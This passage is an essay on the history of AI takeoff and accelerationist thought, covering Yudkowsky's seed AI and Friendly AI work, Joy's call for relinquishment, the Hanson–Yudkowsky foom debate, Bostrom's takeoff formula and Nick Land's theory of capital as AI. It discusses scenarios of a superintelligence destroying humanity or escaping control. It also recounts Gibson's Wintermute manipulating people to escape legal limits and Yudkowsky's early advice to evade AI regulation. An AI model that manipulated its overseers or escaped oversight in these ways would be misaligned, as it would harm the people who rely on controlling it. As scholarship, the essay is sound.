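The death toll is the weakest of the three reasons for haste. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would cost about 55 million lives, or 0.9 percent of the six billion people then living. Even if a successful superintelligence would have saved all of them, delay would save more of those six billion if the extra year of work lowered the chance that the machine killed everyone by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If there were also a 5 percent chance each year of a nanotechnological war that killed everyone, the extra year would have to lower the risk by about six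 points. The fear of nanotechnology is therefore a much stronger reason for haste. So is the belief that the machine's values would turn out well without deliberate effort, since an extra year of work would then improve little.

Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that his dedication to reaching the singularity was almost the same whether he put the probabilities of the darker outcomes at 0 or 90 percent. He asked whether it would be so terrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, when it would certainly die within a billion years anyway. His position is consistent if the alternative is near-certain extinction with nothing to follow. If people could have waited safely for even a few decades, the difference between 0 and 90 percent would have mattered a great deal.

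### A plan and an institute

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target date for the singularity but preferred 2005, because he thought nanotechnology might leave no more time than that. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and rise past human level by recursive self-improvement. His model was Lenat's Eurisko, which he thought was the only earlier attempt at a complete artificial mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure. But Eurisko had failed at self-improvement, which a seed AI would need.

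The plan's first step was for volunteers to write an open-source AI that helped programmers find errors in their code. Companies would adopt it to save money and then pay to improve it, and the resulting industry would speed up work on the seed AI. Commercial growth would fund research that led beyond it. This is close to the loop that the philosophers of capitalism described, although Yudkowsky meant to use it for his own purpose.

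He did not want to speed up everything. For the following ten years he favoured applications that would help people adapt, such as educational software, over those that would raise productivity so fast as to cause mass unemployment. He also proposed designing survival stations in space in case nanotechnology came first. He argued that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, or evade the rules if those attempts succeeded, and that the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

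The plan also called for a non-profit organisation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in July 2000. In a notice that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity. By then the institute was also studying "Friendly AI", or how to design AI with benevolent goals, so its founders no longer left the machine's values entirely to the machine. It had also dropped the idea of an open-source industry. According to a note Yudkowsky added to the plan, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages.

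### Bill Joy and the case for giving things up

The best-known objection came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and had read Moravec. He took their forecasts seriously and expected computers to be about a million times more powerful by 2030, but he disagreed with their conclusion. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but he thought small groups with the right knowledge could misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. The products of all three might also copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Joy proposed that people relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. Inspectors would check compliance, as they might under a treaty on biological weapons, and scientists would take an oath not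 to work on weapons of mass destruction.

More replied for the Extropians in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future". He argued that nobody could enforce relinquishment worldwide, and that it would be wrong to try, because people would go on dying of diseases and old age that the forbidden research might have cured. Yudkowsky made the enforcement argument at greater length in the *Principles*. He argued that if the democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it in secret, and that banning one technology would make it easier to ban the rest. He added that nobody knows enough to choose which technologies to stop, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could make, and compared selective bans to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

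Joy's example gives the enforcement argument some support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme. But the United States had given up its own weapons, and few countries have built such arsenals since, so relinquishment achieved something even though a major power cheated. Yudkowsky himself supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from spreading, and objected only to stopping their development. That distinction would not have satisfied Joy, who feared technologies that would spread as easily as the knowledge of how to make them. Kurzweil also rejected a general halt, but he accepted a narrow form of relinquishment in which engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

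## The case for solving control before takeoff

Yudkowsky continued to oppose relinquishment for years after Joy's article, but between 2000 and 2002 he stopped believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. That belief had made speed look safe to him. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he now concluded that anyone who built a superintelligence without knowing how to set its goals would probably kill everyone.

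### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of autobiographical blog posts from September 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his early confidence to *A Step Farther Out*, a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that he read at nine. He grew up seeing history as a contest between the scientists and engineers who raised living standards and the people who opposed vaccination and steam engines. He came to distrust anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence.

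He also had a more formal argument in 1997, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has the same value, so this possibility cannot affect any choice and can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it. He concluded that building one is right if anything is. He thought anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to mean either that this would be right or that nothing was right, and in the second case the objection had no force.

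Yudkowsky overlooked the possibility that a machine could know what was right and not care, because he thought any mind that understood what was right would be compelled to do it. That belief contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new institute, was probably one of them, and Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong to take his money and ignore his wishes. He began to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality. He thought he was repairing a minor flaw, but the work made him consider for the first time how to write a goal into a machine.

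*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study, uses the term "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond human level. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail as the AI improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. In one of his examples, an AI tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. In 2001 he found this example less worrying than it sounds. Everyone can see that the outcome is unfriendly, so he hoped that an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement would avoid it, although a machine could understand the judgement perfectly and still not act on it.

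The study's policy chapter argued against both regulation and relinquishment, and favoured selective support for particular technologies. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected to Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and called his neglect of politics a fundamental error. Pueyo later made a similar complaint, that writers throughout the debate that followed treated a hostile superintelligence as a programming failure and did not question the economic system that would produce it.

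In 2001, Yudkowsky still wanted the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he blames this on admitting his mistake a little at a time, which let him keep the plan and change only his reasons for it.

The larger change came in 2002, when Yudkowsky found a more general way to think about intelligence. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and for a story he never finished, he invented a third thing, a mindless physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he came to see all three as optimization processes, which steer the future into a small part of what is possible. An AI of this kind needs a model that connects actions with outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and it will work equally well with any ranking. Yudkowsky then saw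 that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

This account relies on Yudkowsky's memory, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. However, in a mailing-list message from December 2004, he was already calling his earlier belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake (Yudkowsky, 2004).

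### Why he stopped hurrying

Many AI researchers, and at one time Yudkowsky himself, argued that if a careful project delayed its work to make it safe, a careless one would finish first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that the problem does not get easier when the competition is weak, so even the best project in the world can build a machine that kills everyone. He decided that the only safe course was to admit that he did not yet know how to build an AI, although this meant a great loss of status in a field that respected people with code to show.

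Whether this is good advice depends on how much safety a project loses by hurrying. Suppose a careful project has a 90 percent chance of making its machine safe but only a 10 percent chance of finishing first, and a careless rival's machine has a 5 percent chance of being safe. The chance of a good outcome is 13.5 percent. If the careful project hurries, so that it finishes first half the time but has only a 40 percent chance of making its machine safe, the chance of a good outcome rises to 22.5 percent. If hurrying leaves it with no chance of making its machine safe, the figure falls to 2.5 percent. Yudkowsky believed the last case was close to the truth, because he thought only a tiny fraction of possible designs were safe and nobody would find one by luck.

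Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, disagreed in the comments on the post. He thought that people working on safety without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods available, was unlikely to finish first and so would probably have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness could not be added to a finished AI as a separate part, and that researchers could not see what the problem required while watching their rivals. His reply addresses the first objection better than the second. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, accepted that it could be right to cut some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned against using the argument in a biased way.

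### An AI that rewrites its own design

By 2008 Yudkowsky also had a fuller explanation of why nobody would have time to correct a mistake once takeoff had begun. It starts with the seed AI of his 2000 plan, which could redesign itself, whereas people can improve their tools and add to their knowledge but cannot redesign their own brains. If the seed AI found a better way to search for improvements, it would use that method in its next search.

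How far an AI's self-improvement would go depends on how much thinking power it gains by using what it has to improve its programs or hardware. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and makes it the central issue in Good's argument. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection would probably not have kept enlarging the brain for millions of years if each addition had been much less useful than the last. However, larger brains may have stayed useful because there was more and more to learn from other people. In that case, the returns came partly from living in a society, and an AI working alone might not get them.

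Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either stop or accelerate too fast for people to follow, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to produce anything in between. The growth equation gives this claim little support, since every exponent from 0 to 1 produces growth that neither stops nor becomes infinite in a finite time. His argument about speed is stronger. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a doubling that needs thirty years of human thought takes it eleven days, provided it doesn't have to wait for experiments or factories.

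A fast takeoff would also turn a short lead into a very large one. A company with a better product usually has a year or two before others copy it, but a project whose AI improved a thousandfold in a week would be far ahead before its rivals knew about the improvement. Yudkowsky therefore expected a single system to gain the power to decide what happened to everyone else. If so, people would get only one chance to choose its goals, before takeoff.

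### The debate with Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed that intelligent machines would change the world enormously, but he doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from almost no power to overwhelming power. He estimated that Yudkowsky would say more than 10 percent.

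Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

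Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped with typing, filing and communication but left out the most important part, which was improving the human brains that did the thinking. Yudkowsky argued that the relevant precedent was the human brain, which had given one species control of the planet.

They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly a large store of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that Lenat's team had been entering by hand since 1984. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how to build a mind mattered more, and that a well-designed AI could acquire the knowledge for itself. If Hanson was right, no project could get far ahead without the work of many others.

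This led to an argument about trade. Modern economies are productive because firms specialise and buy from one another, and Hanson thought AI developers who shared parts and standards would do better than any project that tried to make everything itself. Yudkowsky doubted AIs with different designs could exchange pieces of their minds as easily as firms exchange components, and thought an AI able to write what it needed would have little reason to trade.

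Hanson also listed the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. The gap tends to grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when each success makes the next one easier. It tends to shrink when competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added the speed at which a competitor can turn its output back into resources, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson was not sure he understood this point, and he saw no reason why AIs should benefit from it more than teams of people with tools.

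Hanson doubted that a takeoff would be local, but he thought growth could still become much faster. In a paper of 2000 he had divided human history into three modes of growth and estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under foraging, and about 140 times faster again under industry. A similar jump from industry would give a doubling time of nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was brain emulation, in which computers run copies of human minds, because firms could then produce workers as fast as they could build computers.

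The forecast is weak, as Hanson admitted, because it rests on only two earlier transitions, and the oldest figures depend on rough estimates of prehistoric populations. The forecast also makes it harder to defend his argument that a single project is unlikely to dominate. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a firm that grows at the same rate as its rival but started a year earlier is about 5 percent larger. If both double every two weeks, a head start of three months makes the first firm about ninety times larger. For growth to be widely shared, as Hanson expects, rivals must therefore copy improvements within weeks, or the leader must depend on its rivals so heavily that they grow along with it.

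Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test to settle the debate, but each gave some idea of what would count against him. Hanson said he could not recall a small team that had suddenly become powerful by using tools to improve one another, so a clear example would weaken his case, as would broader evidence that AI advances through a few large steps. Since Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list, he would have to expect a smaller lead if AI projects copied one another quickly and built on shared designs. His case would also be weaker if returns on cognitive reinvestment fell off sharply. In 2013 he proposed that both sides write down their assumptions about returns as curves and say which curves the historical evidence already ruled out.

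They could apply these tests in 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than all its predecessors. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, because a simple, general design had made centuries of human knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that success at one game was weak evidence about systems that have to do many kinds of work.

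### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than they do.

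Suppose a team supplies 10 units of effort a year and the system supplies as many units as its own level of intelligence. The crossover then comes at level 10, where the total effort is 20. If recalcitrance is also 10 at that point, the system is gaining 2 levels a year. What happens next depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Levels gained per year at level 10 | Levels gained per year at level 100 | Time from level 10 to level 100 |
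|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 2 | 1.1 | 73 years |
| Stays at 10 | 2 | 11 | 17 years |
| Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | 2 | 110 | 6 years |

In the last case, the system would reach infinity less than a year after reaching level 100. As with the growth equation, the initial speed does not show which case applies.

Bostrom thought that recalcitrance, a system's resistance to being made more intelligent, might well be low around human level. A working program might already have plenty of computing power to spread to, and it could quickly read much of what people have written. A project might also lack just one essential idea and advance suddenly when someone found it. He therefore considered a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, less likely than a faster one.

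The formula usefully separates how much effort goes into AI from how much progress that effort produces, which people often confuse. But nobody can measure recalcitrance except by dividing effort by progress, so the formula cannot predict a takeoff without a further theory of how recalcitrance will change, and Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have accepted the formula and still disagreed.

### Changing the order of inventions

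Bostrom's practical advice rests on differential technological development, a principle he first proposed in 2002. Under this principle, people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause human extinction, and speed up technologies that protect against them. He assumed that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. They may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, which matters because a vaccine, for example, is worth much more if it is developed before the engineered virus.

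Yudkowsky had used the same kind of reasoning in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence with the right goals could protect people from other dangers, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. But he distinguished risks that accumulate each year from risks that come with a transition and depend mainly on how well people have prepared for it. If the other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile if the extra work on control lowers the risk from takeoff by more than that.

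Like the accelerationists, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect a runaway process that feeds on its own results, that rivals have strong reasons to join and that people cannot steer once it is well under way. Accelerationists conclude that people should push the process forward or give up trying to hold it back, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom conclude that people must solve the problem of control before it starts, because they will not be able to do so afterwards. The same forecast of takeoff can lead to either conclusion. Yudkowsky gave both kinds of advice within a few years while expecting much the same explosion, because he had changed his mind about the values a machine would have at the end of it.

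Differential development is harder to practise when the dangerous technology and the protective one come out of the same research. A vaccine is separate from the virus it protects against, but if Legg was right that people need a concrete AI design before they can make it safe, work on control will also bring takeoff closer. Secrecy could limit this effect, but researchers would lose outside criticism.

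Yudkowsky's own plan was for a small group to do the work on control. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he explains that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it". It would recruit and fund people who could map out the theoretical problems. The plan could succeed only if they finished the theory before anyone else built the machine, and it had no way to slow others down.

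## Nick Land and the claim that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Nick Land, who lectured in philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, argued that capitalism is itself an artificial intelligence, which has been assembling itself for about five centuries and uses people as material until it can do without them. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, by contrast, treated the economy as the setting in which somebody might build a superintelligent machine. Land worked out most of his theory between 1992 and 1994, before Yudkowsky's first essay on the singularity. He drew mainly on Marx and on the French philosophers who tried to combine Marx with Freud after the uprising of May 1968.

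### Marx and his French readers

In a speech of January 1848, Marx said that tariffs were conservative and that free trade was destructive, because it broke up old nationalities and drove the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme. For that reason alone, he said, he would vote for free trade. Land counts the speech as early accelerationism, and it does recommend speeding capitalism up. But Marx wanted this because he expected the workers to take over at the end. Land drops that expectation but still wants capitalism to speed up, so he needs another reason to welcome it.

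Marx came closer to Land's picture in the "Fragment on Machines", from his notebooks of 1857–58. As Mackay and Avanessian explain in the accelerationist anthology *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), the fragment contrasts a tool, which extends the skill of the worker who holds it, with an automatic system of machines. In such a system, the worker becomes a "conscious organ" of the machinery, and the knowledge that runs the factory acts on him as an alien power. Marx again saw a way out, because he thought the same machinery would reduce the need for labour so much that a system measuring wealth in labour time would break down.

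Jacques Camatte, a French Marxist writing in the 1970s, thought Marx had been too hopeful. By Mackay and Avanessian's account, he argued that capital had become independent of human will and had left nothing in people that could revolt against it. He advised abandoning the whole world that capital had made, and he strongly influenced anarchists who reject industrial society. Land describes capital in a very similar way but welcomes this development.

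Land took his main concept, deterritorialization, from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where it means the dissolving of fixed social forms. For example, when English landowners enclosed the commons, villagers lost the fields and customs that had fixed their place in society, and had to sell their labour wherever someone would buy it. Deleuze and Guattari paired this with an opposite movement, reterritorialization. In their account, capitalism dissolves old ties to get labour and trade, and ties people down again through the family, the nation and the state to keep the resulting society governable. In the passage that ends with "accelerate the process", they reject the advice of the economist Samir Amin, who wanted poor countries to withdraw from the world market, and suggest that deterritorialization has not yet gone far enough.

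In an early essay, Land argued that trade tends to dissolve tribe, family and race, but that the nation-state restores them. According to the *Editors' Introduction* to his collected writings (Mackay and Brassier, 2011), he used apartheid as the model of a modern economy because it drew black workers into the labour market while keeping them out of the nation. He looked to a militant feminism to end this compromise between trade and the nation-state. By 1993, according to *The no-human future* (Le, 2026), he had come to think that capitalist technology would be more destructive than any human rebel could be.

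With this change, Land stopped treating reterritorialization as part of capitalism. In "Machinic Desire", which an abstract for a later reprint dates to 1993, he equates deterritorialization with positive feedback and reterritorialization with negative feedback. The negative feedback comes from families, governments and socialist parties, which he calls the "human security system". He treats them as capitalism's enemies, whereas Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism itself produced such structures. By 2017 Land was writing that deterritorialization is the only thing accelerationism has ever talked about.

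Deleuze and Guattari became more cautious in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), where they warned, with fascism in mind, that people who dissolve every structure may end in plain destruction. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, a study of Land's idea of capital, complains that Land brushed these warnings aside. Land did answer them, in an essay reprinted in his collected writings, *Fanged Noumena* (2011). He argued that Nazism was a politics of effort and of wanting to be in the right, and so the opposite of letting go. He concluded that revolution "is not a duty, but surrender". This reply concerns the psychology of fascism and does not show that capitalism, which needs courts to enforce contracts and people to raise workers, could run without the structures he wanted to dissolve.

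Land took from Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) the idea that desire runs through the economy itself, so nobody can judge capitalism from wants that lie outside it. Lyotard shocked the French left by claiming that industrial workers had enjoyed the machinery that was ruining their bodies. In "Machinic Desire" Land calls "Do we want capitalism?" a naive question because capital helps shape what people want. But he objected that Lyotard's account of cybernetics left out positive feedback, which he thought was the important part. Lyotard described feedback as a device that measures each disturbance against a fixed reference and cancels it, as a thermostat does, and he treated economic growth as the same device on a rising scale.

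### Runaway circuits, cyberpunk and the CCRU

Land set out his own account of feedback in "Circuitries" (1992). Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was mainly interested in keeping systems stable, and Land quotes a later textbook that says unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in. Land accepted this for what he called short-range runaway circuits, such as a reaction that burns up its fuel. In a long-range runaway circuit, he argued, the system redesigns itself as it grows, so it need not stop when one kind of growth is exhausted. Railways are a possible illustration. A railway boom ends when a country has all the lines it can use, but if the profits have meanwhile gone into electricity and steel, investment continues in a new form. Amy Ireland (2017), a sympathetic reader of Land, adds that such a process eventually produces changes in kind, which no single scale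 can measure.

This is the best idea in Land's early work, because it answers the standard reason for expecting runaway processes to burn out. It resembles Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves and has the same gap: although each technology has so far always made the next one possible, this doesn't prove that another will be there when it is needed.

Land took much of his imagery from cyberpunk, the science fiction of the 1980s in which corporations and computer networks have outgrown governments. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute manipulates the people it has hired into freeing it from legal limits on its intelligence, while the "Turing" police try to stop it. Turing cops appear throughout Land's essays, and "Machinic Desire" opens with the scene from the film *Blade Runner* in which an investigator tests whether a man is artificial. These borrowings let Land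 vividly describe an intelligence that works through people who think they are pursuing their own ends. They also make it hard to tell which sentences he would defend as true, because he rarely shows where argument stops and fiction begins.

He first gave "Meltdown", the most famous of these texts, as a talk at Warwick's Virtual Futures conference in May 1994. According to a RealClearBooks profile, *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he spoke at ten in the morning, when most of the audience was worn out from a rave in the student union the night before. The most quoted line from this period is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, also dates to 1994.

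Land and the cyberfeminist philosopher Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick in 1995. Its circle included the critic Mark Fisher, who later attacked Land's politics from the left, and the musician Steve Goodman, known as Kode9. They published pamphlets and staged events that combined philosophy with jungle music, horror fiction and an occult number system. Spike Art Magazine notes that they took a lot of amphetamines to help them do this. The university expelled the unit from its philosophy department in 1997. Land resigned the following year, had a breakdown and later moved to Shanghai, where he took up anti-democratic politics.

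Land had written his main early essays on capital before the CCRU existed. The unit contributed the concept of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true. Unlike a superstition, which is just a false belief, a hyperstition changes what people do, and their actions bring about what it describes. Land's favourite example was cyberspace. Gibson, who knew very little about computers, invented the word for a story in 1982. Engineers and investors who had read him then set out to build something like it. Each success made the idea more believable and brought in more money, so the story became part of a positive feedback loop.

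Sociologists had long written about self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the rumour that ruins a sound bank. The CCRU also suggested that someone could start one on purpose, with a story that nobody yet believed. But belief can produce only what people are able to build or do. Perpetual-motion machines, for example, have attracted investors, and none has worked.

### The argument in steps

Land never lists his premises. Put together from "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire", "Meltdown" and the later essay "Teleoplexy" (2014), the argument runs roughly as follows:

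1. Markets process information, since prices combine what many buyers and sellers know.
2. Profit pays for better processing. A firm with better machines earns more and can buy better machines again, and its competitors have to follow.
3. The loop closes when markets produce machines that take over the market's own work of calculating and investing.
4. As the loop closes, human purposes have less and less influence on where it goes.
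5. Conclusion: capitalism is an artificial intelligence in the making, and people are its temporary host.

The first step in Land's argument is close to Hayek's view of markets. Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, and compares trying to rescue an economy by removing its markets to trying to free a worker from false ideas by removing his cortex.

He supports the second step with the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's idea of capital as a detour. Suppose a fisherman who catches ten fish a day by hand saves enough of them to spend a week making a net, and then catches thirty a day. The saving is economic and the net is technical, but neither is any use without the other. In "Teleoplexy", Land therefore treats technology and the economy as one process, which he calls "techonomic", and defines acceleration as the way this process unfolds in time.

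The third step connects the theory to AI. "Meltdown" begins with the Renaissance and the first ocean trade, and moves on to the point where markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" (quoted in Hickman 2014, *Technocapitalism*). In "Teleoplexy", the price system would then discover the prices that best suited its own technical development, and would direct money into automation, self-replication and self-improvement until it escaped into an intelligence explosion, a term Land takes from Good. Land calls the outcome "Techonomic Singularity".

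Land's fourth step relies on a reversal of means and ends. People build machines to get what they want, but competition rewards whoever reinvests more of the proceeds in machines, so machines gradually become the purpose of production. Land thinks greed doesn't explain this. An investor trying to double ten billion dollars can hardly be doing it for anything he wants to buy, and Land regards him as a component that the process has not yet automated. Millions of people own shares through funds they never look at, and Land considers their ownership about as nominal as a voter's sovereignty.

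The word "host" in the conclusion comes from biology. In "Machinic Desire" Land cites a passage from Moravec's *Mind Children* about the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves. On this theory, DNA began as a minor part of their machinery, took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay. Land expects machines to replace human beings in the same way. The comparison shows how a process can outgrow whatever started it, but it gives no reason to think that machines will outgrow people, who, unlike clay, can foresee being replaced.

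Land also describes capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an intelligence that does not yet exist. Taken literally, this means that effects can come before their causes. "Teleoplexy" allows a more sober reading, based on how investors price assets. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a factory that will be worth 100 million dollars in ten years is worth about 51 million today, and its owners can borrow against that sum to hire workers and buy steel. The factory's future value does not exist yet, but the expectation of it already directs part of the economy. Such expectations can be wrong, as they were for the investors who lost their money in the railway and internet bubbles.

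Unlike most of Land's writing, "Meltdown" dates the process, listing thresholds that begin with 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980 and 1996. The intervals halve each time, from 256 years to 16, and if continued forever they add up to 512 years, so Mackay and Brassier give 2012 as the year in which Land's circuit reaches infinite density. The growth equation with an exponent of 2 follows the same pattern, as does the series that Yudkowsky used in 1996. Yudkowsky derived his series from an assumption about research speed, whereas Land appears simply to have chosen dates that fit. No singularity occurred in 2012. "Circuitries" had been more careful, allowing that artificial intelligence might need a few decades to overtake the biological kind.

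### One destination or one thing

Land stated his thesis most directly in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014), remarks he gave to a conference in March 2014. He said that one question had guided his work for twenty years, which was whether capitalism and AI have the same end. He had noticed that people who once tried to build AI had begun to ask how to protect humanity from it, and he thought this repeated an old argument in political economy. In both, one side trusts a self-organizing process and the other wants to control it. He had first found the connection between capitalism and AI in Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* (1994), which compared markets with simple robots and with randomly wired networks that develop order on their own.

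These are good observations about how people argue, but they don't show that capitalism and AI are the same thing. Two processes can both be self-organizing and have nothing else in common, as a market and a snowflake do. Land's word "teleological" limits the claim to where capitalism and AI are heading. In a 2017 interview that Tuomas quotes, Land went further and called them the same phenomenon. The weaker claim is a forecast, and would come true if automated firms one day ran the economy without people. The stronger claim implies that an AI already exists, so Land needs to show that a market is intelligent in some sense that a river carving a route to the sea is not.

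The steps of his argument correspond quite closely to Good's:

| Step | Good (1965) | Land (1992–2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People build one machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity | Markets already process more information than anyone can, so nobody has to build a first machine |
| Why the output speeds up the process | Designing machines is an intellectual activity | Profit buys better machines, which earn more profit |
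| Who makes the improvements | Each machine designs the next | People and machines together, with the share of people shrinking |
| Why the series does not stall | Left unstated | Competition forces everyone to continue, and the process changes form when one kind of growth runs out |
| Outcome | An intelligence explosion, safe if the machine is docile | An intelligence explosion that leaves people behind, with no condition that could make it safe |

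Land has more to say than Good about why the series of improvements should continue. But his reason is economic, and it only shows that firms will keep trying to improve their machines. It does not show whether each improvement will cost more than the last, because competition cannot reduce the inherent cost of an invention.

The larger difference is when the loop starts. Good's begins with a future machine, but if Land is right, the loop has been running since the Renaissance and should be visible in the economic record. Growth sped up enormously in the centuries up to about 1970, which supports him, but the record since then supports him much less. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. A Marxist commentary, *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, raises a related objection. It contrasts the acceleration of computerized finance with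 a long-term fall in the rate of profit, which it says has left states, households and companies in debt.

Land could reply that output is the wrong measure. In "Teleoplexy", he describes the growth of a quantity that he identifies with intelligence and that shows up only indirectly in productivity, competitiveness and asset values. He concedes that nobody can yet measure it, because prices are relative to one another and include guesses about the future, and the financial markets that would do the measuring are part of what he wants to measure. He adds that the statistics may miss some of the growth, since a household that buys a computer or a 3D printer counts as a consumer even if it has acquired a small factory. He writes that accelerationism must eventually measure this quantity "or disintegrate trying". Until someone does measure it, no slowdown could count against the theory.

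### Unconditional accelerationism

If the process runs itself, it is not obvious what an accelerationist should do. Land's 1990s essays still gave advice. "Machinic Desire" calls for ever more uninhibited markets and repeats Deleuze and Guattari's instruction to go further. In his 2017 introduction, Land looks to a group of younger writers whose position he calls unconditional accelerationism, or U/acc, to distinguish it from the left-wing and right-wing kinds. Left-wing and right-wing accelerationists support the process only if it leads somewhere they want to go. Unconditional accelerationists believe it will continue whatever anyone thinks of it, and they offer no programme for bringing it about. One of them, Vincent Garton, called this attitude "antipraxis".

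Land supports this position with an argument about time. Deliberation takes months or years, and people assume they will always have roughly as long as before. If events speed up and deliberation doesn't, each decision comes later relative to the events it was meant to address. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law on a technology. If the technology is replaced every ten years, the law is in force for seven of them, but if it is replaced every two years, the law is out of date before it passes. Institutions then become paralysed, and Land counts this paralysis as part of the acceleration.

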